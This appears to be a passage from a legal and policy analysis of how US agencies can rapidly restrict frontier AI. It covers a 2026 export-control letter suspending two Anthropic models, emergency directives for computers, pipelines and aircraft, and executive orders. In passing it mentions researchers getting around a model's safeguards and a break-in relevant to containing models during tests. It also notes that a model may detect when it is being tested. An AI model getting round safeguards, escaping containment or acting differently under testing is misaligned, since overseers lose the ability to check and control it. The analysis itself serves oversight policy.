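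2. **What has changed, and when?** Good evidence would be dated test results, company records or a serious incident. Forecasts and open letters help to explain the danger but do not show that it has just become urgent. If the best evidence is secret, the agency can ask to show it to the judges privately, but it still has to publish reasons that make sense without it.
3. **What would happen during the comment period?** On the urgent schedule, an ordinary rule takes 94 days longer than an interim one. At ten times today's pace, that is more than two and a half years' worth of AI progress. The agency would need measurements to support the figure of ten, since a judge could dismiss it as speculation.
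4. **How long has the agency waited?** It should aim to publish within two months of the new evidence and keep a log of what it did in that time. A draft that has been ready for a year saves time but is awkward in court, because the agency could have asked for comments on it. Taking comments on the draft before any emergency would remove the problem.
5. **Is the rule as narrow as the emergency?** A pause for one kind of research is easier to defend than a licensing system for all AI. An expiry date, an immediate comment period and a timetable for the final rule would also help, although none of them amounts to good cause.

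In December 2026 this rule would probably fail on the second question, because a challenger would surely quote Google's October finding of no significant acceleration. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July, would be better evidence for a rule on containing models during tests. But more than four months have passed since that disclosure, and by early 2027 the delay will reach six months, which courts have counted against other agencies.

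## Ordering a named company to act: the export-control letter of June 2026

An agency that cannot yet justify a rule for every AI developer may still be able to order one of them to act. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within five hours customers worldwide were losing access to both. Commerce acted under export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep military and other sensitive technology away from hostile countries.

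### How access can count as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover technology as well as goods. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, known as a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague from India, the regulations count this as an export to India unless the colleague has a US green card.

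Many exports need no licence. BIS can require one from everyone by issuing a rule, or from a single company by sending an "is informed" letter that specifies which exports now need a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately and avoids the delay of notice and comment. BIS normally keeps the letter confidential, so the public may learn of it only if the company discloses it.

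BIS had used these letters for AI chips before. On August 26, 2022, it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The general chip controls of October 2022 followed 42 days later. In April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia another letter, about the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges. Three months later the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20.

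The Anthropic letter concerned software used over the internet and covered every foreign person in the world, whereas the Nvidia letters concerned physical products and a limited set of destinations.

### The 18-day suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told the government. The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

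| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | 3 days before |
| June 12, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the letter | 0 |
| June 12, about 8:50pm | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension | 3.5 hours |
| June 12, 9:59pm | One user's access to Fable ends | 4.6 hours |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at Commerce | 3 days |
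| June 23 | A customer sues the government | 11 days |
| June 26 | Commerce allows Mythos for selected US institutions | 14 days |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 18 days |
| July 1 | Anthropic starts restoring Fable | 19 days |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the time of the letter. The time of the notice is less certain. The monitoring site IsDown, in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), logged it at 12:50am on June 13, which is 8:50pm on June 12 in Washington if the site uses universal time. The 9:59pm entry comes from a user's log in Willison's blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

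The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic describes the order as effective immediately. On either account the company finished complying late, but Commerce does not seem to have objected. Adoption, entry into force and the compliance date all fell on the same evening. Commerce made no announcement, so the public learned of the order from Anthropic.

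### Why Americans lost access too

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An American citizen could in theory have kept using Fable, but an email address and a payment card don't show a customer's citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

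Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A wilful violation of the export-control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so a filter that misjudged one user in a thousand could have led to hundreds of thousands of violations. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone and asked Amazon's cloud service to do the same in all regions.

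Lutnick's letter set out how to apply for a licence, but under the regulation he used, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The two sides negotiated instead, and Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often than before.

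In a letter on June 26, Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The letter also freed Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos but did not mention Fable. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls four days later. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

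### The legal basis

For the first few days, until Bloomberg published the text of the letter on June 16, outsiders had to guess which power Commerce had used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) assumed it was the power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, which Commerce had used for some earlier chip letters. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick's letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations.

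Section 4817 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies, but only those that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public notice and comment. The controls can include "informing a person that a license is required for export", which seems to fit the June letter exactly. In November 2018, Commerce asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but only in broad categories and more than seven years before these models existed. A court might not accept that request as identifying them.

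The military-intelligence power in section 744.22(b) requires no such process. BIS may send a letter if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or a military intelligence service in one of a few listed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines that end use as work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of such a service. Searching software for flaws would not obviously count, but BIS can also base a letter on the risk that the item will reach the service itself.

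In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using those grounds to require licences for every foreign person, regardless of country. Commerce could answer that a ban limited to the listed countries would not have worked, because a Russian officer can easily open an account through a German company.

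A more basic problem is whether answering a user's question releases any technology, since a Fable user sees the model's replies but not its weights or code. Between 2009 and 2014, BIS issued three advisory opinions, and companies concluded from them that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to such access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

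Commerce's best reply may be that a model can be copied through distillation, in which someone sends it a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review disputes this reply by comparing distillation with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

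Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which a single reply could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory might justify blocking dangerous replies, but it would support a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch those replies, which was the point in dispute.

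Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable and its replies are "informational materials", which Congress exempts from economic sanctions to protect the free flow of ideas. Harvard Law Review treats export law as lacking this exemption, but section 4817 cross-references it, so the second argument may be stronger than it looks.

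Such lawsuits are hard to win quickly. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the court review that agencies ordinarily face, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech filed its complaint, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

### Whether the order was justified

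Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, which it considered narrow, and said the flaws Fable found were minor and could be found by other public models. In its later tests, every model it tried, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic also argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government recalled models over bypasses like this one, since perfect resistance to bypasses does not seem possible at present.

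Officials described a more serious danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A cautious official might also have reasoned that if one partner could get around the safeguards within three days, others would later find worse methods.

The public evidence favours Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied most of it. The company reports that testers at CAISI, part of Commerce, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they also thought so on June 12, it is hard to see why Commerce needed to act that evening. The government has not published an assessment that would resolve this question.

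Earlier in 2026 the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves the order was a punishment, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the administration sent the order in a private letter without stating its reasons.

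Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the procedure before a House committee in July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because BIS needs approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments for licence applications but not for these letters. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

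Kessler may well be right about the usual practice for letters, but section 4817 has its own requirement for identifying the technology in the first place. Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick about this in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what criteria Commerce had used and whether rival developers should expect the same treatment.

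At the hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to all. The objection has practical force because other developers could not tell from the letter what they had to fix, and customers had no warning and no way to appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of its control list, which would at least let every developer know the limits.

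Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. President Trump had set up a voluntary review of new models ten days before the letter, and Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. On June 26, the day Commerce partly lifted the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the government's request. The letter may therefore have influenced companies it was not addressed to.

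### What made it fast

The order took effect within hours partly because one official could issue it. Lutnick did not need to propose anything, collect comments or wait for other departments. His staff may also have had a head start. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had considered export controls a few weeks earlier because a South Korean telecommunications company had access to Mythos. They held off after Anthropic ended the company's access.

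The models were also easy to switch off because they ran on servers that Anthropic and a few cloud companies controlled, and customers had no copies. If Anthropic had sold the models as files to install, it would have had to ask each customer to delete them.

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. It had strong reasons to obey: it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its staff faced criminal penalties. Trump said the company had responded quickly because of the "tremendous liability", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The order was also easier to accept because all of Anthropic's other models stayed online. A company might resist much harder if it believed that the model covered by the order was about to put it years ahead of its rivals.

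The problem was also unusually easy to detect, because Fable was a public product and an outside company tested it and reported what it found. Fable was shut down only three days after its release, well within even the two-week budget.

### Training, internal use and published weights

In the hypothetical case that began on March 1, a letter could have cut drafting to one day and removed the 15-day wait. If the company had complied the same day, the total delay would have fallen from 42 days to 18, including 17 for detection and decision. But export law probably would not have covered the case, because it regulates the transfer of technology, not its use. A company that trains a model on American servers and lets only American employees work with it does not export anything.

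BIS could still make the work harder. Access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology, so a letter could bar employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from having it. Many of the best AI researchers are foreign nationals, and Rozenshtein warns that such a ban might exclude the people needed to fix a dangerous model. The ban would also hinder a company less as a takeoff proceeded, because a company whose models did most of its research would depend less on its foreign staff.

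An export letter is better suited to keeping weights inside the country. If officials feared that a developer would copy a model to a data centre abroad to escape a later order, they could within hours require a licence for the transfer. This use fits the regulations best, and it could give an agency with power over the model itself, if one existed, more time to act.

An export-control letter can do little about model weights that have already been published. The export regulations exempt software that is available to the public, and BIS cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. BIS might try to stop a developer just before publication, but it would then have to defend the order under the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licence requirements for publishing encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. That opinion is not binding,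 because the court later withdrew it to rehear the case, and judges might treat weights, which are files of numbers, differently from code that people can read.

The letter also did not cover foreign developers. One of the models that reproduced the findings in Amazon's report was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. Kimi K2.7 stayed available throughout the 18 days that Fable was offline.

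## Emergency directives to agencies, airlines and infrastructure operators

The June 2026 order to Anthropic was so unusual that outside lawyers had to guess which power the Commerce Department had used. Other agencies issue urgent orders routinely, and the recipients know what to expect. Three systems for issuing them, covering government computers, pipelines and aircraft, are old enough to show how fast such orders work and how well people obey them.

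| | Government computers | Pipelines | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Required finding | A substantial threat to an agency's information security | An immediate threat to transport security | An unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft of the same design |
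| Who must obey | Federal civilian agencies | Operators that TSA has named as critical | Owners and operators of the aircraft |
| Checks on compliance | Agencies' reports and technical data | Incident reports, security plans, inspections | FAA inspectors, maintenance records |

### Government computers

CISA has spent more than four years on its cyber incident reporting rule, but it can order a federal agency to unplug a device by the next day. Its September 2025 directive, *ED 25-03*, sets out the legal basis for such orders. CISA may act on a known or reasonably suspected threat, and civilian agencies must comply. The power doesn't extend to military or intelligence systems, and it covers a private company's systems only if the company runs them on an agency's behalf.

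| Directive | Issued | First duties | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED 21-01, SolarWinds network software | December 13, 2020 | Disconnect the software and report back | Noon the next day |
| ED 25-03, Cisco firewalls | September 25, 2025 | Check for intruders, install updates | 11:59pm the next day |
| ED 26-03, Cisco network-management systems | February 25, 2026 | Send an inventory, then install updates | 11:59pm the next day, then 5pm the day after |

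The 2025 directive required agencies to copy the memory of each Cisco firewall that faced the public internet and send the copy to CISA. If the copy contained signs of an intruder, they had to disconnect the device from the network but leave it switched on to preserve evidence. They also had a week to send CISA a full inventory and report the actions they had taken.

Agencies complied less well than they reported. On November 12, CISA said it had found devices that agencies had marked as "patched" but were still vulnerable, and attackers were still exploiting the flaws, according to The Record's *Federal agencies not fully patching vulnerable Cisco devices*. CISA was partly to blame, because its directive had asked for "the latest Cisco-provided updates" without giving version numbers. Some agencies could not find the right software, SecurityWeek reported, so 47 days after the original deadline,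 CISA published a list of minimum versions and told agencies to patch again.

An earlier directive failed for a different reason. On January 19, 2024, CISA told agencies to apply a temporary fix to remote-access devices made by Ivanti. Attackers found ways around the fix, and on January 31 CISA gave agencies about two days to disconnect the devices.

ED 26-03 appears to be the latest emergency directive. It required agencies to install updates, collect logs, search for intruders and rebuild any system that an attacker had fully controlled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*. Two weeks later, CISA (2026) added further actions and another reporting duty.

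Many agencies rent computing from cloud companies, which CISA cannot directly order to act, so it works through FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. On the evening CISA issued ED 26-03, FedRAMP emailed every provider in its marketplace, saying "This is a real emergency" (FedRAMP, *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems*, 2026). Providers had until 5pm on February 27 to report. In an earlier emergency, FedRAMP (2025) had told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if it did not respond. That saves time, but agencies may treat a provider that missed the email as safe.

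The two-day deadline was short compared with the time it took to detect the problem. According to Hackread's *US Agencies Face CISA Deadline Over Critical Cisco SD-WAN Flaw*, attackers had been exploiting one of the flaws since 2023, at least two years before CISA first ordered a fix.

CISA handles more routine flaws through standing directives, which let it set patching deadlines without writing a new directive each time. The newest, issued in June 2026, requires agencies to rank flaws by real-world risk instead of a standard severity score (Mascellino, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, 2026). In late October CISA gave agencies only days to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use (Federal News Network, *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs*, 2026). Another order gave them until November 10 to fix a flaw in Node.js, which runs many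 web servers. That deadline fell 20 days after the developers released a repair, by the dates in *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (Rojas, 2026).

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia, attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware. The company shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines for about a week, and drivers on the East Coast queued for petrol.

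TSA is best known for screening airline passengers, but it also oversees pipeline security. Congress authorized it to regulate pipelines in 2007, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, but it relied on voluntary guidelines for the next 14 years. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, it used an emergency power that lets its administrator issue directives without public comment if transport security is under immediate threat. A board of senior officials must ratify the directive within 90 days, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

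TSA then tried to turn its emergency measures into a permanent rule, so the same agency has regulated the same subject by both routes:

| Step | Date | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, by TSA's dating | May 8, 2021 | 0 |
| First directive | May 27, 2021 | 19 |
| Board ratifies it | July 3, 2021 | 56 |
| TSA announces a second, stricter directive | July 20, 2021 | 73 |
| TSA announces a rewritten second directive | July 21, 2022 | 439 |
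| Proposed permanent rule | November 7, 2024 | 1,279 |
| Comments close | February 5, 2025 | 1,369 |
| Rule still unfinished | June 26, 2026 | 1,875 |

The last date comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). By that date, the ordinary route had taken almost a hundred times as long as the first directive and had not bound anyone.

The proposed rule would go further than the first directive, which required operators only to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to CISA and assess their own weaknesses. The directive applied only to operators that TSA had already identified as most critical, according to GableGotwals' *The TSA Pipeline Security Directive* (2021). The proposed rule would cover 293 operators, including railways and bus companies. Most would need a TSA-approved security programme with yearly evaluations, and TSA estimated the total cost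 at $2.14 billion over ten years. The directives probably slowed the rule, because TSA had less reason to hurry once the most critical operators had binding duties.

Haste caused the most trouble in the second directive. It prescribed specific technical measures, and pipeline companies objected that some of them suited office computers better than the machinery that controls pumps and valves. An update can require a restart, and an operator may not be able to interrupt a pipeline as easily as an office computer. A year later TSA rewrote the directive to let operators choose their own methods, provided they followed a TSA-approved plan. MSSP Alert's *TSA Adds 3 Security Requirements for Oil and Natural Gas Pipeline Owners* lists the plan among the new requirements. TSA also relaxed the first directive, extending the deadline for reporting an incident from 12 hours to 24.

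TSA has renewed the directives about once a year. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 20 for pipelines and railways since the original two. GAO counts only five, apparently because it treats each series of renewals as one. After five years, this looks more like ordinary regulation without public comment than an emergency measure. TSA says in its defence that it consulted the industry and had each step approved. It also asked for public comments on a permanent rule in 2022, but by then the first directives had been binding on operators for months.

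TSA also did not always know which operators were complying. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that TSA needed to track operators' progress better and follow up more often.

### Grounding aircraft

On the evening of January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The FAA grounded the affected aircraft less than 24 hours later.

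The order, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024), is three pages long and took effect "upon receipt". It banned further flight until operators had inspected each aircraft, and repaired it if necessary, using a method approved by a named FAA manager. A division director signed the order on a Saturday, without needing to involve a cabinet secretary.

An airworthiness directive is legally a rule. The FAA found good cause to skip prior comment on this one, published it in the Federal Register on January 18, and took comments until March 4 (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2024). The directive could bind airlines 12 days before publication because the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency enforce a rule against anyone who has actually received it. An agency with good cause for an urgent AI rule could likewise bind a dozen developers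 before publication by sending them the text directly.

The FAA also certified that the directive was not a "significant regulatory action", which avoided a White House review. It estimated that inspections would cost no more than $680 per aircraft, but this excluded the cost of cancelled flights, and Alaska Airlines later put its own loss at about $160 million. An agency that paused the most valuable AI models would find it harder to certify that its rule was not significant.

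Returning the aircraft to service took much longer. The FAA first expected each inspection to take four to eight hours. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) reports that the agency approved an inspection method on January 8, but by the next day Boeing was revising its instructions after feedback. The FAA then asked for data from 40 trial inspections before deciding. It approved the final process on January 24, 18 days after the grounding.

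The directive also left out the 737-900ER, an older model with similar door plugs. The FAA later issued a safety alert about that model.

Alaska Airlines grounded its 65 aircraft of this type on the night of the accident, before the FAA acted. By the next morning it had cleared 18 of them to fly because of recent maintenance checks, according to Flightradar24's timeline. It took them out of service again after the FAA's order. The order mattered, even though the airline had first stopped voluntarily, because the airline could no longer decide for itself when to resume.

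The second case began on November 4, 2025, when the left engine and its mounting broke away from a UPS MD-11 cargo plane as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky, and the plane crashed. The FAA grounded all MD-11s four days later. UPS and FedEx had already grounded theirs (Duster 2025, *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded*), and Boeing had recommended doing so (Broderick, *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*).

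The FAA did not yet know why the engine had come off (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet’s Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe*, 2025). To act, it only had to find that the same unsafe condition probably existed in other aircraft of that design. Six days after the first order, it extended the grounding to DC-10s and MD-10s, whose engine mountings are similar (AVweb, *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*).

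This standard would suit AI in one respect. A dangerous flaw in one copy of an AI model is present in every copy, because the copies are identical, whereas aircraft of the same type can differ in wear and repairs. The flaw is weaker evidence about a rival company's model, which may not share it.

A quick directive can still contain the wrong remedy. In November 2018, nine days after a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the suspected fault, but let the aircraft keep flying. The FAA grounded the fleet only after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later, killing all 157 people on board.

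### Which conditions exist for AI

These agencies can act quickly largely because they know whom to contact, can name a specific action to require, employ people who understand the equipment and regularly receive reports from those they supervise. These conditions hold only partly for AI companies and data centres.

| Condition | AI laboratories | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Known list of those bound | Mostly | Partly |
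| Specific action | For public models | For a whole site, but rarely for one model |
| Technical staff in government | A few | Few with AI expertise |
| Routine reporting | Some, mainly under state and EU law | Very little about AI use |

The list of laboratories would be short, since Commerce's unfinished 2024 reporting rule would have covered at most 15 companies. Officials could find most of the big data centres from planning records and electricity contracts, but they would need longer to find out which customer was running what inside them.

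An order to ground an aircraft, disconnect a firewall or withdraw a public model is simple. An order to stop unsupervised AI research is closer to TSA's second directive, because the developer would have to decide which of its thousands of computing jobs count as research and how much human involvement counts as supervision. An order to cut power to a data centre would be clearer, but the same building might also serve hospitals and banks.

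The agency would also have to say how a company could get permission to restart. The FAA took 18 days to decide how to inspect a door panel, a part its engineers understood well. Nobody has an equally reliable inspection for an AI model, particularly one that can detect when it is being tested. A pause meant to last a few days could therefore become open-ended, so a company would have a strong reason to fight it from the start.

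Expertise would be another constraint. The FAA has its own engineers but still depends on the manufacturer. Its 2024 directive, for example, let specially authorized Boeing staff approve certain repairs. An AI regulator would probably depend even more on the company it was regulating. CAISI has testers but no power to give orders. CISA has experience giving orders, and some proposals would use it to carry out AI shutdowns, but it is still rebuilding after staff cuts (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

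Reporting is probably the most serious gap. CISA found the badly patched firewalls because agencies had to send it inventories that it could check. California requires large AI developers to report incidents and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither duty produces a current list of which models are running and what they are allowed to do. A model can also keep running inside a company's own data centre without any outward sign, whereas anyone can see on a flight-tracking website whether a grounded aircraft has taken off.

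The existing powers could still protect some of the organisations that use AI. If attackers took over a commercial AI service, CISA could order civilian agencies to disconnect from it within a day, and TSA could order critical pipeline operators to keep the service away from their control systems. Neither agency could order the developer to switch the model off.

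## Executive orders and national emergency powers

A president can sign an executive order within hours of deciding to act, but the order binds only the government's own officials. The president cannot use one to give CISA or TSA power over AI developers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that an order cannot create new regulations, penalties or licensing systems unless it carries out powers that a statute already grants. A president who wanted to stop a training run would therefore have to look for a suitable power among the emergency powers that Congress has passed.

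### What happens on signature

Some orders use a power that Congress gave to the president personally, and these can bind the public within days. Most orders on AI have instead given officials tasks with deadlines. For example, a January 2025 order gave senior advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The plan, which the White House published in July, created no duties for companies.

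The deadlines are also less binding than they look. Executive orders usually end with a clause that stops anyone from enforcing them in court, so if an agency is late, only the president can make it comply. The next president can revoke the whole order by signing another.

President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023, shows that officials can finish some tasks quickly but not others. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful models. Commerce met that deadline with a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act, but it never finished the rule that would have required regular reports.

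Biden's order also told Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who used the companies' computers to train large models. Commerce proposed that rule in January 2024 and did not finish it either. President Trump revoked the order after 448 days. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could restart the survey without asking Congress.

### The order of June 2, 2026

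Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The law firm Lewis Brisbois calls it a notable departure for an administration that had resisted such measures. Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and how mandatory the review of new models should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Those weeks are part of the decision stage of the total delay, and an executive order does not shorten that stage.

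*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 30 days for most of its cyber defence tasks, a deadline the Congressional Research Service puts at July 2. Officials had to strengthen government computer systems and set up a clearinghouse where the AI industry and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

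Officials had 60 days to complete the tasks on frontier models. They had to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a company could ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

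In the order, the 30 days come before the company releases the model to its trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The public might therefore have to wait considerably longer than a month.

The White House said on August 3, about four months after the Mythos announcement, that it had met its deadline, according to The Next Web. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with companies the next day but did not plan to publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified, and only participating companies can see the framework itself, which is unclassified.

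*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported that more than ten companies attended the meeting and that Trump's advisers told them the government would not, for the time being, test open-weight models, which anyone can download. The article added that it was unclear whether the text was really final. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

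Even if every company took part, the framework would be a poor tool against a fast takeoff. Its threshold concerns hacking, so it might not cover a model that was very good at AI research but not at hacking. The 30-day window also opens only when a company plans to give the model to someone else. It would never open for a company that kept its best model for its own researchers, although that company could still volunteer access.

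### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

OpenAI went through a similar review before the framework existed. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios reported in June that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

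The limited release began on June 26. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this the next day. The public launch followed on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), 13 days after the limited release began. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but did not say which.

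The administration denies that it approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. OpenAI confirmed the government's request but described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to another Fortune article (2026).

Adam Conner rejects this account in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner, who also wrote the October article on the unpublished framework, works for the Center, a think tank that opposes Trump on most issues. He argues that the White House now acts as a licensing authority because it sets the standards, picks the early users and decides when the public gets access. He sees the export-control letter to Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.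 Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by 高, uses the milder term "soft compliance", but she too thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

The June order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only its own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already had, including Commerce's power over exports. The wording therefore doesn't support Conner's claim that the letter to Anthropic starkly contradicts the order. It also weakens the White House's defence, because the official told Axios that the order bars any mandatory licensing, when it only doesn't authorize it.

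Fear of a similar letter can't fully explain OpenAI's behaviour, because according to Axios' source, the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Still, OpenAI had wanted an open launch on June 26, gave it up when officials asked, and launched two days after they were satisfied. No law required it to wait, but it acted much as a licence applicant would. While the framework is secret, it is hard to judge whether every developer now has to do the same.

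A request suits an official in a hurry because it needs no statute, finding or comment period. In this case it worked almost at once, but a request depends entirely on the company's consent. De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. She proposes letting a company release its model at the end of the period unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons in writing.

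### The "super intelligence" order and accord

On September 29 Trump signed another executive order, and he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Neither document is new safety law.

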